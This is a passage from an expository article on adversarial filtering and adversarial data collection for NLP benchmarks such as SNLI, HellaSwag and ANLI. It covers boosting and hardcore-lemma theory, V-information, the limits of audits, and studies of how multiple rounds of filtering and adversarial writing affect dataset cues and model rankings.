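On the left, the designer chooses the weights and the adversary responds with the best classifier. On the right, the adversary chooses a vote and the designer responds with the item on which the vote does worst. Both sides have the same value, *v*, which cannot be negative because any classifier with a negative edge has an opposite with a positive edge.

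If *v* = 0, there are weights under which no classifier has a positive edge. None can have a negative edge either, because its opposite would then have a positive one, so every classifier in the family has exactly 50% accuracy under these weights. If *v* is greater than 0, some weighted vote makes *yᵢ* Σ *p*(*h*) *h*(*xᵢ*) positive on every item, so it labels every item correctly. Exactly one of these two cases holds.

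The same mathematics underlies boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one. *Efficient, Noise-Tolerant, and Private Learning via Boosting* (2020) credits Freund and Schapire with turning a table of each classifier's mistakes into a game in 1996, and *Online Learning* (2019) derives boosting from such a game. If, for every weighting of the examples, some classifier in the family does better than a coin flip, boosting can build a vote that makes no mistakes on the dataset. *Of Dice and Games* (2024) extends the result to cases where some errors count more than others, and concludes that there is "no middle ground" between a coin flip and the strongest possible learner.

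### Four items

The four phrases that Schwartz and Stanovsky used to discuss balance can serve as an example. Let the family consist of three rules and their opposites. The "good" rule outputs positive if the phrase contains "good" and negative otherwise, the "very" rule does the same with "very", and the third rule always outputs positive.

| Phrase | Label | "Good" rule | "Very" rule | Always positive |
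|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | positive | right | right | right |
| very bad | negative | right | wrong | wrong |
| not good | negative | wrong | right | wrong |
| not bad | positive | wrong | wrong | right |

With equal weights, every rule in the family gets two of the four phrases right, which is chance accuracy, so *v* = 0.

Deleting "not bad" turns a set with no usable cue into a completely predictable one. A majority vote of the "good" rule, the "very" rule and "always negative" gets the other three phrases right. However those phrases are weighted, at least one of the three rules is therefore right on two thirds of the weight or more, so no weighting can hold the family at chance.

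The same vote gets three of the original four phrases right, even though each of its members gets only two right. Keeping every member of a family at chance therefore does not keep their votes at chance. A neural network also combines many simple features, so a dataset can keep every one-word rule at chance and still contain patterns that a network can use.

The example also shows why fitting a dataset is different from predicting held-out items. A learner trained on the first three phrases can fit them perfectly with the vote, but it then wrongly labels "not bad" as negative. The same thing happens whichever phrase is held out, so accuracy is 100% on the training items and 0% on the held-out ones. AFLite would therefore give all four phrases a predictability score of zero and keep them.

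The game-theory result is about fit, whereas AFLite measures held-out accuracy. A large enough family of classifiers can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so a vote that makes no mistakes on a dataset is not evidence of a cue. Testing whether the dataset has a regularity that carries over to new items still requires holding some items out.

### The hard part shrinks as classifiers improve

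Most datasets are a mixture of predictable and unpredictable items. Telgarsky (2011), in *A Primal-Dual Convergence Analysis of Boosting*, proved that a two-label dataset divides into these two parts in exactly one way. A single weighted vote of the classifiers in the family labels every predictable item correctly and ties on the rest. Telgarsky calls the rest the hard core. An item belongs to it if it has some weight in at least one weighting that gives every classifier in the family exactly 50% accuracy. For example, if two items have opposite labels but every classifier gives them the same output, both belong to the hard core, because giving each of them half the weight leaves every classifier at 50%.

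Telgarsky's result is about how fast boosting works, so applying it to benchmark filtering is an inference. But the hard core is a natural candidate for what an ideal filter should keep, and it helps explain why filtering with a better adversary leaves fewer items. If a new family contains all the old classifiers and some new ones, any weighting that holds the new family at chance also holds the old one at chance. The new hard core therefore lies within the old one, and may be identical to it. Once the family contains a classifier that answers every item correctly, the hard core is empty.

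AFLite's results on SNLI fit this pattern, since filtering with a stronger network left fewer items each time, but they do not prove it because AFLite does not compute a hard core.

Telgarsky's result does not say how big the hard core will be. A famous lemma that Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 does, in exchange for allowing classifiers a small edge. Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala (2026), in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*, state it for any family of classifiers and any two numbers δ and ε between 0 and 1. At least one of the following is true:

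- a vote of about log(1/δ)/ε² family members, up to a constant factor, labels at least a share 1 − δ of the items correctly
- some part of the data, making up at least 2δ of it by weight, holds every family member to an accuracy of at most 1/2 + ε

If δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, either a vote of roughly a thousand classifiers gets 90% of the items right, or there is a subset containing at least a fifth of the dataset on which no single classifier is more than 55% accurate. That fraction is twice δ, which makes sense because a classifier that guesses on a fifth of the items gets about half of those wrong, or a tenth of the dataset.

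*The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (2024) credits Klivans and Servedio with noticing that this is boosting in reverse. If there is no hard part of the required size, then on every large enough part of the data, some classifier has an edge over random guessing. A boosting algorithm that never puts too much weight on any single item can combine these classifiers into an accurate vote. So if no accurate vote exists, there must be a hard part.

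Gopalan and colleagues also describe the hard part in terms of noise. Suppose the labels of the easy items are replaced with coin tosses, instead of the items being deleted. If the hard part makes up a fifth of the data, randomising the other four fifths is enough to make all the labels look random to the family. The less noise this takes, the harder the original labels were to predict. The randomised data would be no use as a benchmark, but the amount of noise needed measures how much the family can exploit.

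However, the hard part is only hard for classifiers weaker than those the designer started with. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (Kumar, 2025) gives a version for circuits, which are programs built from simple logic gates. If every circuit with *s* gates gets at least a fraction δ of the inputs wrong, there is a hard set of inputs on which every circuit with about *s*·γ²/log(1/δ) gates is right at most 1/2 + γ of the time. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, those circuits are roughly a thousand times smaller, again ignoring a constant factor.

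Kumar also proved that a loss of this kind is unavoidable in nearly all cases of interest. For some labellings, every circuit with *s* gates makes many mistakes, yet for any weighting of the inputs, some circuit with about *s*·γ² gates still beats chance by the stated margin. Kumar's example gives random labels to combinations of a few input bits. If the inputs are divided into blocks, the labels in a block will rarely split exactly in half, so a small circuit that gives each block its majority label does slightly better than chance. The result concerns circuits rather than benchmarks, but it suggests that a dataset which defeats one adversary may not defeat a much larger one.

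### More than two labels

When a benchmark has more than two answer choices, as SNLI (three labels) and HellaSwag (four options) do, it is possible that no weighting of the items reduces a classifier to chance and that no vote answers every item correctly. Suppose a classifier can always rule out one wrong label out of three but must guess between the other two, so it scores 50%. No weighting can lower that score to the 33.3% chance level, because the classifier has the same advantage on every item. A vote may still fail to answer every item correctly, because the classifier has no information about which of the two remaining labels is right.

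Gopalan and colleagues use a case like this to show that the two-label lemma does not carry over directly. They prove several replacements, each for a different measure of error. In a benchmark with three or more options, a filter may therefore find neither a part that holds the family to chance accuracy nor a classifier that solves the dataset. The family's accuracy may settle in between.

Errors in the answer key are also likely to stay in the hard part, as they can in AFLite's output, because a classifier that can do the task predicts a different label. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) proves something similar for benchmarks that grow by adding items the current classifier gets wrong. If the share of randomly labelled items in the population is larger than the error that training normally leaves, these items soon make up a substantial part of the benchmark.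 The proof covers adding items rather than deleting them, so it supports the conclusion about filtering only by analogy.

### Every possible classifier

Even if filtering reduces one family of classifiers to chance accuracy, it cannot do this to every classifier while people can still answer the questions, because a program that answered them the same way would beat chance. Every classifier would be held to chance only if the official answers had nothing to do with the questions. A filter therefore needs an adversary that can find cues but cannot do the task.

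To describe this more precisely, one needs a measure of information that takes the classifier into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed one, which they call V-information. Let *X* be the input, *Y* the label and *V* a family of models that give a probability to each label. The family's remaining uncertainty about the label is

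*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = the smallest average of −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*) over all models *f* in *V*,

where *f*[*X*](*Y*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the same quantity when the models see an empty input and can only learn how common each label is. The V-information is the difference,

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*),

or how many bits of uncertainty the input removes for the best model in the family.

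Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to explain the role of the family. Claude Shannon's classic measure, mutual information, is the same for an encrypted text as for the original, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. But a program that classifies ordinary English can extract practically nothing from the encrypted version, so for that family the text's V-information is close to zero. Decrypting the text creates usable information without adding any in Shannon's sense. Training a neural network to produce better embeddings can do the same, so later classifiers can easily use a cue that earlier ones could not detect.

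When the family includes every possible function, V-information becomes Shannon's measure. If each question has one official answer, the full question then removes all uncertainty about the label, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for three equally common labels, and no filter can change that. But if a designer has balanced the hypotheses exactly, the hypothesis alone contains zero bits about the label, even for a family with unlimited computing power. Exact balancing works against every classifier because it removes the information from the hypothesis, whereas adversarial filtering only makes the information harder for certain classifiers to use.

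Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the measure to SNLI. These are the average bits that BERT's base version could extract about items with each label.

| What BERT sees | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| The same words in random order | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Only the words that both share | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
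| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

A negative number means that BERT did slightly worse with the input than without it. BERT gets about 48% as many bits from the hypothesis alone as from the complete pair. Shuffling the words in the pair reduces the bits by only about 6%, although word order often matters for whether one sentence follows from another.

These SNLI figures apply only to BERT. Among the four models that Ethayarajh and colleagues compared on the same test set, BART extracted the most usable information and the small version of GPT-2 the least. A task is never harder for a model family than for a smaller family it contains, as long as both can learn how common the labels are. The amount of usable information in a dataset's cues therefore depends on the model, and filtering that reduces it to zero for one model may still leave some for another.

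*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies a similar idea to data in general. It divides the information in a dataset into structure and randomness, and defines both relative to a fixed amount of computation. More computation can reveal structure in what looked like noise.

### What an audit can certify

An audit can prove that a cue exists, because one classifier that reliably beats chance without doing the task is enough. Proving that no cue exists is much harder, and small test sets are part of the reason. With *n* items and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is

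√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*).

For 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a cue only if the classifier scored at least about 52.6%. If a cue raised accuracy from 50% to 52%, the test would miss it about two times in three. To detect it 90% of the time, the auditor would need about 5,400 items, or about 21,000 for a cue that raised accuracy by one point. Many filtered test sets are smaller than that. WinoGrande's, for example, has 1,767 questions.

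An auditor who tests weak cues one at a time can pass a dataset that a larger network would solve easily by combining many of them.

A richer family of models catches more cues but makes a negative result harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues proved a limit on the error in measured V-information, which tightens with more data and loosens with a more complex family. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses V-information to build automatic tests for datasets, also treats the measured values as estimates. A simple family allows a fairly precise statement about a narrow class of cues. A large neural network covers far more, but if it finds no cues, the reason may be that none exist, that it had too little training data, or that training went wrong, as BERT's sometimes did on HellaSwag.

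In principle, some cues would escape every practical audit. Cryptographers use functions whose output looks random to anyone without a secret key. Suppose a benchmark designer used such a function to decide, from the wording of each question, whether the right answer comes first or second. A program with the key would always find the right answer without understanding anything. If the cryptography is sound, no efficient test could tell the order of the answers from a random one without the key.

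Crowd workers do not produce text with cipher-like patterns, so this limits what an auditor can prove but is unlikely to be a flaw in a real benchmark. The more realistic risk is a pattern that current auditors cannot detect but models released a year later can. An accurate certificate would therefore list the classifiers the auditor tried, their inputs, the amount of training data and the smallest effect the test could have detected. It would support a claim such as "no linear classifier on these embeddings beats chance by more than three points", but would not establish that the benchmark has no cues.

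### Is a task solved when the cycle breaks down?

Since no dataset can be safe from every future classifier, Zellers and colleagues judge whether the task is solved by the filtering process rather than by any single dataset. They would call it solved only once "this cycle becomes impossible".

Half of this argument is convincing. If the cycle produces questions that people answer easily and the best model gets wrong, the model has not mastered the task, however well it scored on earlier versions of the benchmark. The new questions are valid counterexamples even if the designer found them by searching for the model's weaknesses, as long as the questions are fair and their answers are correct.

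The other half is much weaker, because the cycle can become impossible for reasons unrelated to the task. With SWAG's old text generator, the cycle could not produce a dataset that was hard for BERT, but it worked again with a better generator. Applying the criterion properly would require proof that no possible generator could restart the cycle, and no experiment can provide that.

A model could also end the cycle by always recognising machine-written text, a skill that filtering is meant to make useless. Such a model would solve every new version in HellaSwag's format, even if it had learned nothing about what usually happens next. The filter would find no wrong endings that the model would pick, so the task would count as solved under the criterion.

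Zellers and colleagues recognised that their proposal depended on text generation and wrote that the task would remain unsolved until generation was solved. But a generator that made no mistakes would end the cycle no matter how badly the classifiers understood the questions.

The criterion is more useful for showing that a model falls short than for showing that it has succeeded. A successful new round shows that the model still lacks something, but a failed round could be due to the model, the generator or a shortage of valid questions. The designer has to find out which, for example by having people write the wrong answers instead of the generator.

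## Does it help if people write new examples against each new model?

In adversarial data collection, people write the items instead of a text generator. A writer reads a passage, writes an item about it and sees how a current model answers, aiming for an item that the model gets wrong but other people get right. Designers then train a stronger model on the new items and start another round. Because this method adds items that a classifier gets wrong, rather than deleting the ones it gets right easily as AFLite does, it cannot run out of items. But it depends on human writers, whose habits introduced the cues in SNLI.

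### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known dataset of this kind, usually called ANLI. Each worker received a short passage and one of the three NLI labels, then wrote a hypothesis that fit the label. After each attempt, the worker saw the probability the model assigned to each label. The task ended when the model chose a wrong label, or after five failed attempts (ten in later rounds). Other people then checked the hypotheses that the model had mislabelled, and writers earned a bonus for each confirmed error. The test sets contain only confirmed errors, but the training data also includes items that the model labelled correctly.

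In round 1 the writers faced BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In round 2 they faced RoBERTa, also trained on the round 1 items, and in round 3 they faced a RoBERTa trained on the items from both earlier rounds. For the last two rounds the researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random each time, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single network.

The models became harder to fool. Confirmed model errors made up 18.3% of the examples people wrote in round 1 and 8.1% in round 2. The figure was 8.6% in round 3, but that round added new kinds of text such as news, fiction and court transcripts. On Wikipedia passages, the only source in the earlier rounds, it fell to 6.9%. Writers also came to rely less on numbers and quantities, which appeared in 38% of the round 1 examples that an expert analysed and in fewer than 20% of those from round 3.

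Meta AI (2020), whose researchers led the project, announced that this approach made the task "impossible to saturate", because designers can respond to any new model with a new round of examples. That claim applies to the procedure, but researchers still use the original three rounds as the benchmark, and scores on those have risen.

When ANLI was released, the best model, a RoBERTa trained on ANLI and three other NLI datasets, scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the test sets for rounds 1, 2 and 3, where chance is 33.3%. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced GPT-3, which was not trained on the task and was given only a few examples in its prompt. On round 3, it closed almost half the gap between chance and the best score, while all its smaller versions stayed at chance. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues found that even the largest of their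 six models, Llama 3.1 405B, did not exceed 70% on that round.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis provide the most recent figures, from November 2026. GPT-4o averaged 71.4% over the three rounds, the open model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 75.2%, and Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, averaged 77.9% on a subset of the items. The 2019 RoBERTa model, which was trained on ANLI, averaged about 56%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so the current best score may be higher. ANLI has remained difficult for much longer than HellaSwag, on which models reached 93% within two years. Wrong labels probably explain little of the remaining gap, since the expert found only 3% to 4% of the items ambiguous or debatable.

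Dynabench, a web platform where people write items against live models, made it easier for others to run such rounds. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning the top models' scores were too close to tell the models apart. They cite Dynabench as a design that resists saturation because its test items keep changing, and they recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly. This part of their argument is a qualitative observation. In their statistical analysis, the best predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and the size of its test set.

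### Old cues and new ones

A benchmark can stay hard and still contain cues. Nie and colleagues therefore ran the hypothesis-only test on ANLI, training RoBERTa on different data each time.

| RoBERTa | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pairs, trained on all datasets | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Hypothesis only, trained on all datasets | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Hypothesis only, trained on ANLI | 51.0% | 42.6% | 41.5% |
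| Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |

In the last row, a model that had learned the habits of SNLI and MultiNLI writers did no better than chance on ANLI, which shows that the old cues were gone. This is expected because ANLI's writers had to fool models that had also learned those habits, and the test sets contain only the items that fooled them.

But a model trained on ANLI's own hypotheses found new cues. After a correction for lucky guesses, its scores suggest that the hypothesis alone was enough to answer about a quarter of the items in round 1 and an eighth of those in rounds 2 and 3. That is a real improvement on SNLI, where the share is more than half. The improvement may have stopped after round 2, since rounds 2 and 3 differ by only 1.1 points, less than the typical chance fluctuation on test sets of this size. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's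 tests, a simple word-counting classifier still scored between 42.0% and 43.1% in all three rounds.

New cues probably survive partly because the model in the loop has trained only on earlier rounds. If the writers in a new round share a new habit, the model has not learned to exploit it, so items that follow the habit can fool the model and enter the test set. AFLite's classifiers, by contrast, train on part of the data they filter. A designer could combine the methods by running a filter over each finished round.

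The habits of individual writers also seem to matter. Nie and colleagues kept some writers' items only in the test sets and checked whether models did worse on them. Before RoBERTa had trained on any ANLI data, it scored 31.4% on these writers' items and 31.1% on the test sets as a whole. After it had trained on all of ANLI, it scored 49.7% on these writers' items and 53.7% overall. BERT and XLNet showed similar gaps of three to five points. Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible, but they seem too large for that. The mix of rounds may differ between the two sets of items, but the pattern is consistent with models partly learning how particular people write.

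What models learned from ANLI depended on which weaknesses its writers had targeted. Adding the ANLI data to RoBERTa's training raised its score on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. But its score rose by just 0.2 points on the SNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and hardly changed on tests that add misleading negations or overlapping words.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

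Three rounds are too few to tell whether the cues would eventually disappear. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds. To keep this affordable, they used only ten premise paragraphs, from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the physicist Michael Faraday. They also reduced the labels to two, entailed and not entailed.

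Three separate groups of workers each wrote 550 hypotheses per round. The first group wrote without a model, as the SNLI workers had. The second tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same. The third tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers kept a hypothesis only if all three checkers, or four out of five, agreed.

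To compare the three datasets, the researchers and some colleagues wrote about 1,000 test items on the same paragraphs without using a model. During the first four rounds, the ordinary data produced the most accurate models. Its benefits then levelled off, and the data written against the updated model overtook it. After 20 rounds, the model trained on that data scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model scored about 79%. Individual crowd workers averaged 93.2%.

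The advantage also appeared with ALBERT, a different network from RoBERTa. ALBERT scored 85.8% after training on the updated-model data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 83.1% with the ordinary data. However, the advantage was limited to the ten paragraphs. On HANS and MultiNLI, all three datasets gave about the same accuracy, and none clearly improved on the starting model. Each adversarial item also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

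The most important figures on cues come from an analysis of the datasets themselves. The two rows of differences in this table are calculated from the published figures.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses kept | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Share of "not entailed" | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Advantage over always answering "not entailed" | 16.9 points | 13.0 points | 15.1 points |
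| Share of "entailed" when nearly all words overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| The same, minus the overall share of "entailed" | 12.7 points | 5.5 points | 1.9 points |

After people had written examples against an improving model for 20 rounds, a classifier that saw only the hypotheses, not the paragraphs, still got 69.7% right. That is 5.7 points lower than for examples written with no model in the loop, but part of the drop comes from a more even split of labels. The classifier's lead over always guessing the most common label fell by less than two points. Updating the model didn't help here either, since the classifier had nearly the same accuracy on examples written against a fixed model.

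In the ordinary data, a hypothesis that took nearly all its words from the paragraph was much more likely than others to be entailed, but this word-overlap cue had almost vanished in the data written against the updated model. Adversarial writing can therefore remove a particular cue without much changing how much a classifier can learn about the label from the hypothesis.

The 69.7% probably overstates the cues in the writing, because some of the classifier's correct answers may come from what it learned about the paragraphs. Each paragraph had about 700 hypotheses, so the classifier could learn what a paragraph contains from their labels, without seeing the text. If several true hypotheses give the name of Faraday's mother, for example, it can learn to associate that name with true hypotheses. The test also pooled all 20 rounds, so it cannot show whether the last rounds contained fewer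 cues than the first. And because the researchers kept hypotheses that had failed to fool the model, an item with an obvious cue could stay in the dataset.

### A randomised comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, had already run a larger experiment with a single round. They used the Dynabench interface, as Wallace and colleagues later did, and randomly assigned workers to write questions against BERT, against a similar network called ELECTRA, or without a model. Without random assignment, the adversarial group might have attracted more skilful writers. All workers saw passages from the same pool of 10,000 Wikipedia introductions and wrote five questions on each. They all received the same base pay, and those facing a model earned a bonus for each question that fooled it.

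The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each condition. Training on adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial test sets. For example, RoBERTa answered 21.9% of the questions in one such set exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. But on nine of 12 other question-answering datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, and on six the difference was more than ten points. The main exception was DROP, the test of counting and arithmetic, whose designers had also collected its questions adversarially.

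The writers' choice of questions helps explain this. In the ELECTRA part of the study, a sample of ordinary questions included 223 about dates. A sample of the same size from the adversarial condition included 157, and the questions that had fooled the model included 86. The writers had probably noticed that the model was good at dates and moved on to other subjects. A dataset written this way reflects one model's weaknesses as well as the task, so it has regularities of its own. Models also generally learned more from a random selection of questions from the adversarial condition than from only those that had fooled the model.

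Wallace and colleagues suspected that a single round had been too short for the benefits to appear. Their results support this for new questions about familiar paragraphs, but not for other datasets. Neither experiment gives much reason to expect that more rounds would produce a model or dataset free of cues.

### Models as writers

Human rounds are slow and expensive (Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000 over seven months), so some recent projects have language models write the examples. In *VAULT* (2025), a version of Llama 4 writes hypotheses meant to fool a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, and three other language models check the labels. The strictest version keeps only the items on which all three agree. This makes it cheap to run many rounds, but the examples again come from a generator with its own style. Proebsting and Poliak found that hypotheses written by language models contained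 stronger cues than human ones, and checking the labels doesn't remove those cues.

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) applies a similar idea to test items by having models write problems for other models to solve. When GPT-4o wrote seven types of problem about anomalies in texts, nine of the twelve models tested averaged between 68% and 73%. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only five points higher than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. So new items don't always separate strong models from weak ones.

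### What further rounds can guarantee

Experiments always stop after some number of rounds, but a mathematical model can describe what happens if the rounds continue. Shirali and colleagues treat the process as alternating between training a model and writing new examples against it. Let *D* be the full population of items that matter, and let ε be the error that remains after training. The process starts with a dataset *D*₀, and round *t* has three steps.

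1. Researchers train a classifier *h*ₜ that gets at most a share ε of the current dataset *D*ₜ wrong.
2. Writers find the items in *D* that *h*ₜ gets wrong.
3. The next dataset is an equal mixture of *D*₀ and the errors found in every round so far.

At the end, all the classifiers vote. The aim is to get the error of this vote well below ε, because the items a single classifier gets wrong may be the ones that matter most in practice. The method rests on the generous assumptions that writers find all the errors and that some classifier in the family answers everything correctly.

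Three rounds are enough for a large improvement. Take the simplest case, in which *D*₀ is the same as *D*, and let *E*ₜ be the set of items that *h*ₜ gets wrong. The first classifier errs on at most a share ε of the population. The second trains on a dataset in which half the weight lies on *E*₀, so

½ P(*E*₁) + ½ P(*E*₁ | *E*₀) ≤ ε.

It can therefore get at most a share 2ε of the first classifier's errors wrong again. Since those errors make up at most ε of the population, the two classifiers are both wrong on at most 2ε · ε = 2ε² of it. The same reasoning limits the errors that the third classifier shares with the first to 3ε², and those it shares with the second to 6ε². A vote of three fails only when at least two of them are wrong, so its error is at most

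2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε².

If ε is 0.01, the guaranteed error drops from 1% to about 0.11%. If ε is 0.1, the bound is 11%, which is no improvement on the 10% of a single classifier. However, the three limits cannot all be reached at once, because a second classifier that errs on 2ε of the population must get all of *E*₀ right. Accounting for this lowers the bound to 6ε², or 6% when ε is 0.1.

More rounds do not guarantee an error below this order of magnitude. Shirali and colleagues prove that with three or more rounds, however the data are mixed or the votes weighted, the process can produce classifiers whose combined vote has an error of at least ε²/8. With ε = 0.1, that is 0.125%, or one item in 800.

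The proof constructs a sequence of classifiers that keep making the same few mistakes. Suppose there are 10,000 items and ε is again 0.1. Each classifier gets 500 items wrong, of which 25 are the same every time and 475 are new. The shared 25 are only 5% of each classifier's errors, so they never have much weight in the next dataset. A new classifier can get all of them wrong and still stay within its permitted 10%. This can continue for 20 rounds, after which the final vote is right on everything except those 25 items. They make up 0.25% of the population, and the general proof guarantees half of that.

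An error of one in 800 would be an excellent result for any benchmark discussed here, so the lower bound is not a practical obstacle in itself. The procedure does not guarantee any further improvement, though a luckier sequence of classifiers could reach zero error.

### Random labels, and a design with layers

The problem is worse if some official answers are arbitrary. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items with two possible labels, and 100 of the items were labeled by coin toss. No classifier can predict those labels, so even a very good one will get about 50 of them wrong. If it also gets 30 of the other 900 items wrong, then 50 of its 80 errors, or about 63%, come from the randomly labeled items. Mixing the original data and these errors in equal parts raises the share of randomly labeled items from 10% to about 36% in a single round.

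This effect underlies the theorem by Shirali and colleagues that randomly labelled items can come to fill much of a growing benchmark. If the share of such items is δ, the effect lasts for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. Models trained on the resulting benchmark may then do badly on the items that have a proper answer.

Human checks are the main defence against unreliable labels. In round 2 of ANLI, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 16.6% of the items, but checkers confirmed only about half of these as model errors. Many of the rest were at least disputable, though not all were mislabelled.

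Shirali and colleagues improve the guarantee by running the three-round process three times in sequence, adding the errors of each finished vote to the starting data for the next run. A final vote then combines the three results. This reduces the error from the order of ε² to the order of ε³, though squaring the error again, as the first layer did, would have given ε⁴. There are again cases in which the error goes no lower than ε³/2, or 0.05% when ε is 0.1. The design takes nine consecutive rounds of writing, and each further layer would triple that number. Methods closer to boosting can reach zero error in theory, but they either take far too long or require reweighting every possible item.

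To see whether bad sequences occur in practice, the researchers simulated the basic process without human writers, using 50,000 SNLI pairs and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. They trained a small network and kept only the items it got right, so that a perfect score was possible. They then trained new networks in rounds, each time giving more weight to items that earlier networks had got wrong. In 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the average error of the networks' vote levelled off above zero.

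The runs that ended badly resembled the sequence in the proof. On SNLI, resemblance after about six rounds had a correlation of 0.68 with the final error, while the error at that point was a poor predictor of the final error. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.46. These networks were very small, so their final error doesn't show what a modern model would do.

All these theorems bound the error of the resulting models, not the number of cues in the dataset. If every hypothesis in *D* that contains "nobody" is a contradiction, a classifier that relies on the word makes no mistakes on those examples. The writers in the mathematical model then have no errors to report, and the process can reach zero error with the cue still in the data. Real writers can do better, because they can invent a sentence in which "nobody" is part of an entailment. Whether they do better depends on whether they notice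 the cue and whether their own habits introduce a new one.

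## What does repeated filtering cost?

Filtering and adversarial writing both lower the scores of current models. The designer hopes scores fall because models can no longer rely on cues, but they also fall when many of the remaining items have wrong official answers, or when the items are just the ones that one particular model happens to get wrong. A benchmark can therefore get harder without measuring the ability any better, and the scores alone don't show whether this has happened.

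### Eighteen adversaries

The most thorough test of this is in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, by Phang, Chen and colleagues. They used 18 pretrained networks, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and four datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI, and the multiple-choice commonsense datasets Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. For each network as the adversary, they trained it on a small part of the training data and used its embeddings to run the variant of AFLite that learns only from training items but also deletes easy test items. This produced 18 filtered versions of each test set. They then trained separate copies of all 18 networks on the full training data and tested them on every version.

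Filtering with stronger adversaries generally produced lower scores. On the unfiltered MultiNLI items, most networks scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest network, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where chance is 33%. The commonsense scores fell less, and most stayed far above chance. The first round of filtering usually deleted more than half of the test items.

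The ranking of the networks also changed with the choice of adversary, even when the researchers excluded the network that had done the filtering. The changes were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI. With the strongest adversaries, every network scored between about 35% and 45% on these datasets, so a few items could move a network several places. On the commonsense questions, stronger networks still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the rankings may be noisy because the remaining items are so hard that all the models score close to chance. In either case, the rankings are a poor basis for choosing between two models.

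Filtering especially hurt the network used as the adversary. When a network was tested on data filtered with its own embeddings, it usually fell several places in the ranking, and no network rose. (The weakest networks were already too low to fall far.) The tested copy and the filtering copy shared only their pretraining, so a model can be at a disadvantage merely because it is related to the adversary. ANLI showed a similar effect in rounds 2 and 3, where the writers had tried to fool RoBERTa's large version. That model scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other networks scored at chance.

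Five people had labelled each SNLI and MultiNLI test item, so Phang and colleagues could check how often the labels agreed. Agreement was very high on the items that the first round deleted, whichever network was the adversary. It was lower on the items that survived all the rounds, and fell further as the adversary got stronger. The researchers could not tell whether the surviving items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. The ten-point fall in human accuracy on filtered SNLI fits any of these explanations.

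Filtering with several adversaries at once might reduce the penalty for any one of them, but it would not solve the problem with the labels, which appeared with every adversary. A 2022 workshop version of the study added a method that alters existing items so that a model gets them wrong, and found the same unstable rankings. It advises researchers to "tread carefully" with all such methods.

### Different without being better

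Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, raise a more basic objection to filtering against a model. A valid test of a task has to cover everything the task requires, including what current models already do well, and filtering removes those parts. If the model used for filtering reliably understands sentences about time, for example, few of them will remain in the test, and a later model that gets them wrong will hardly lose any points.

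They also argue that such a benchmark rewards the wrong kind of progress. A new model can beat the adversary by making fewer errors or just different ones. Suppose a designer starts with 1,000 sound items and keeps only the 100 that model A gets wrong.

| Model | Errors on all 1,000 items | Errors shared with A | Score on all items | Score on A's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
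| B | 100 | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| C | 60 | 55 | 94% | 45% |

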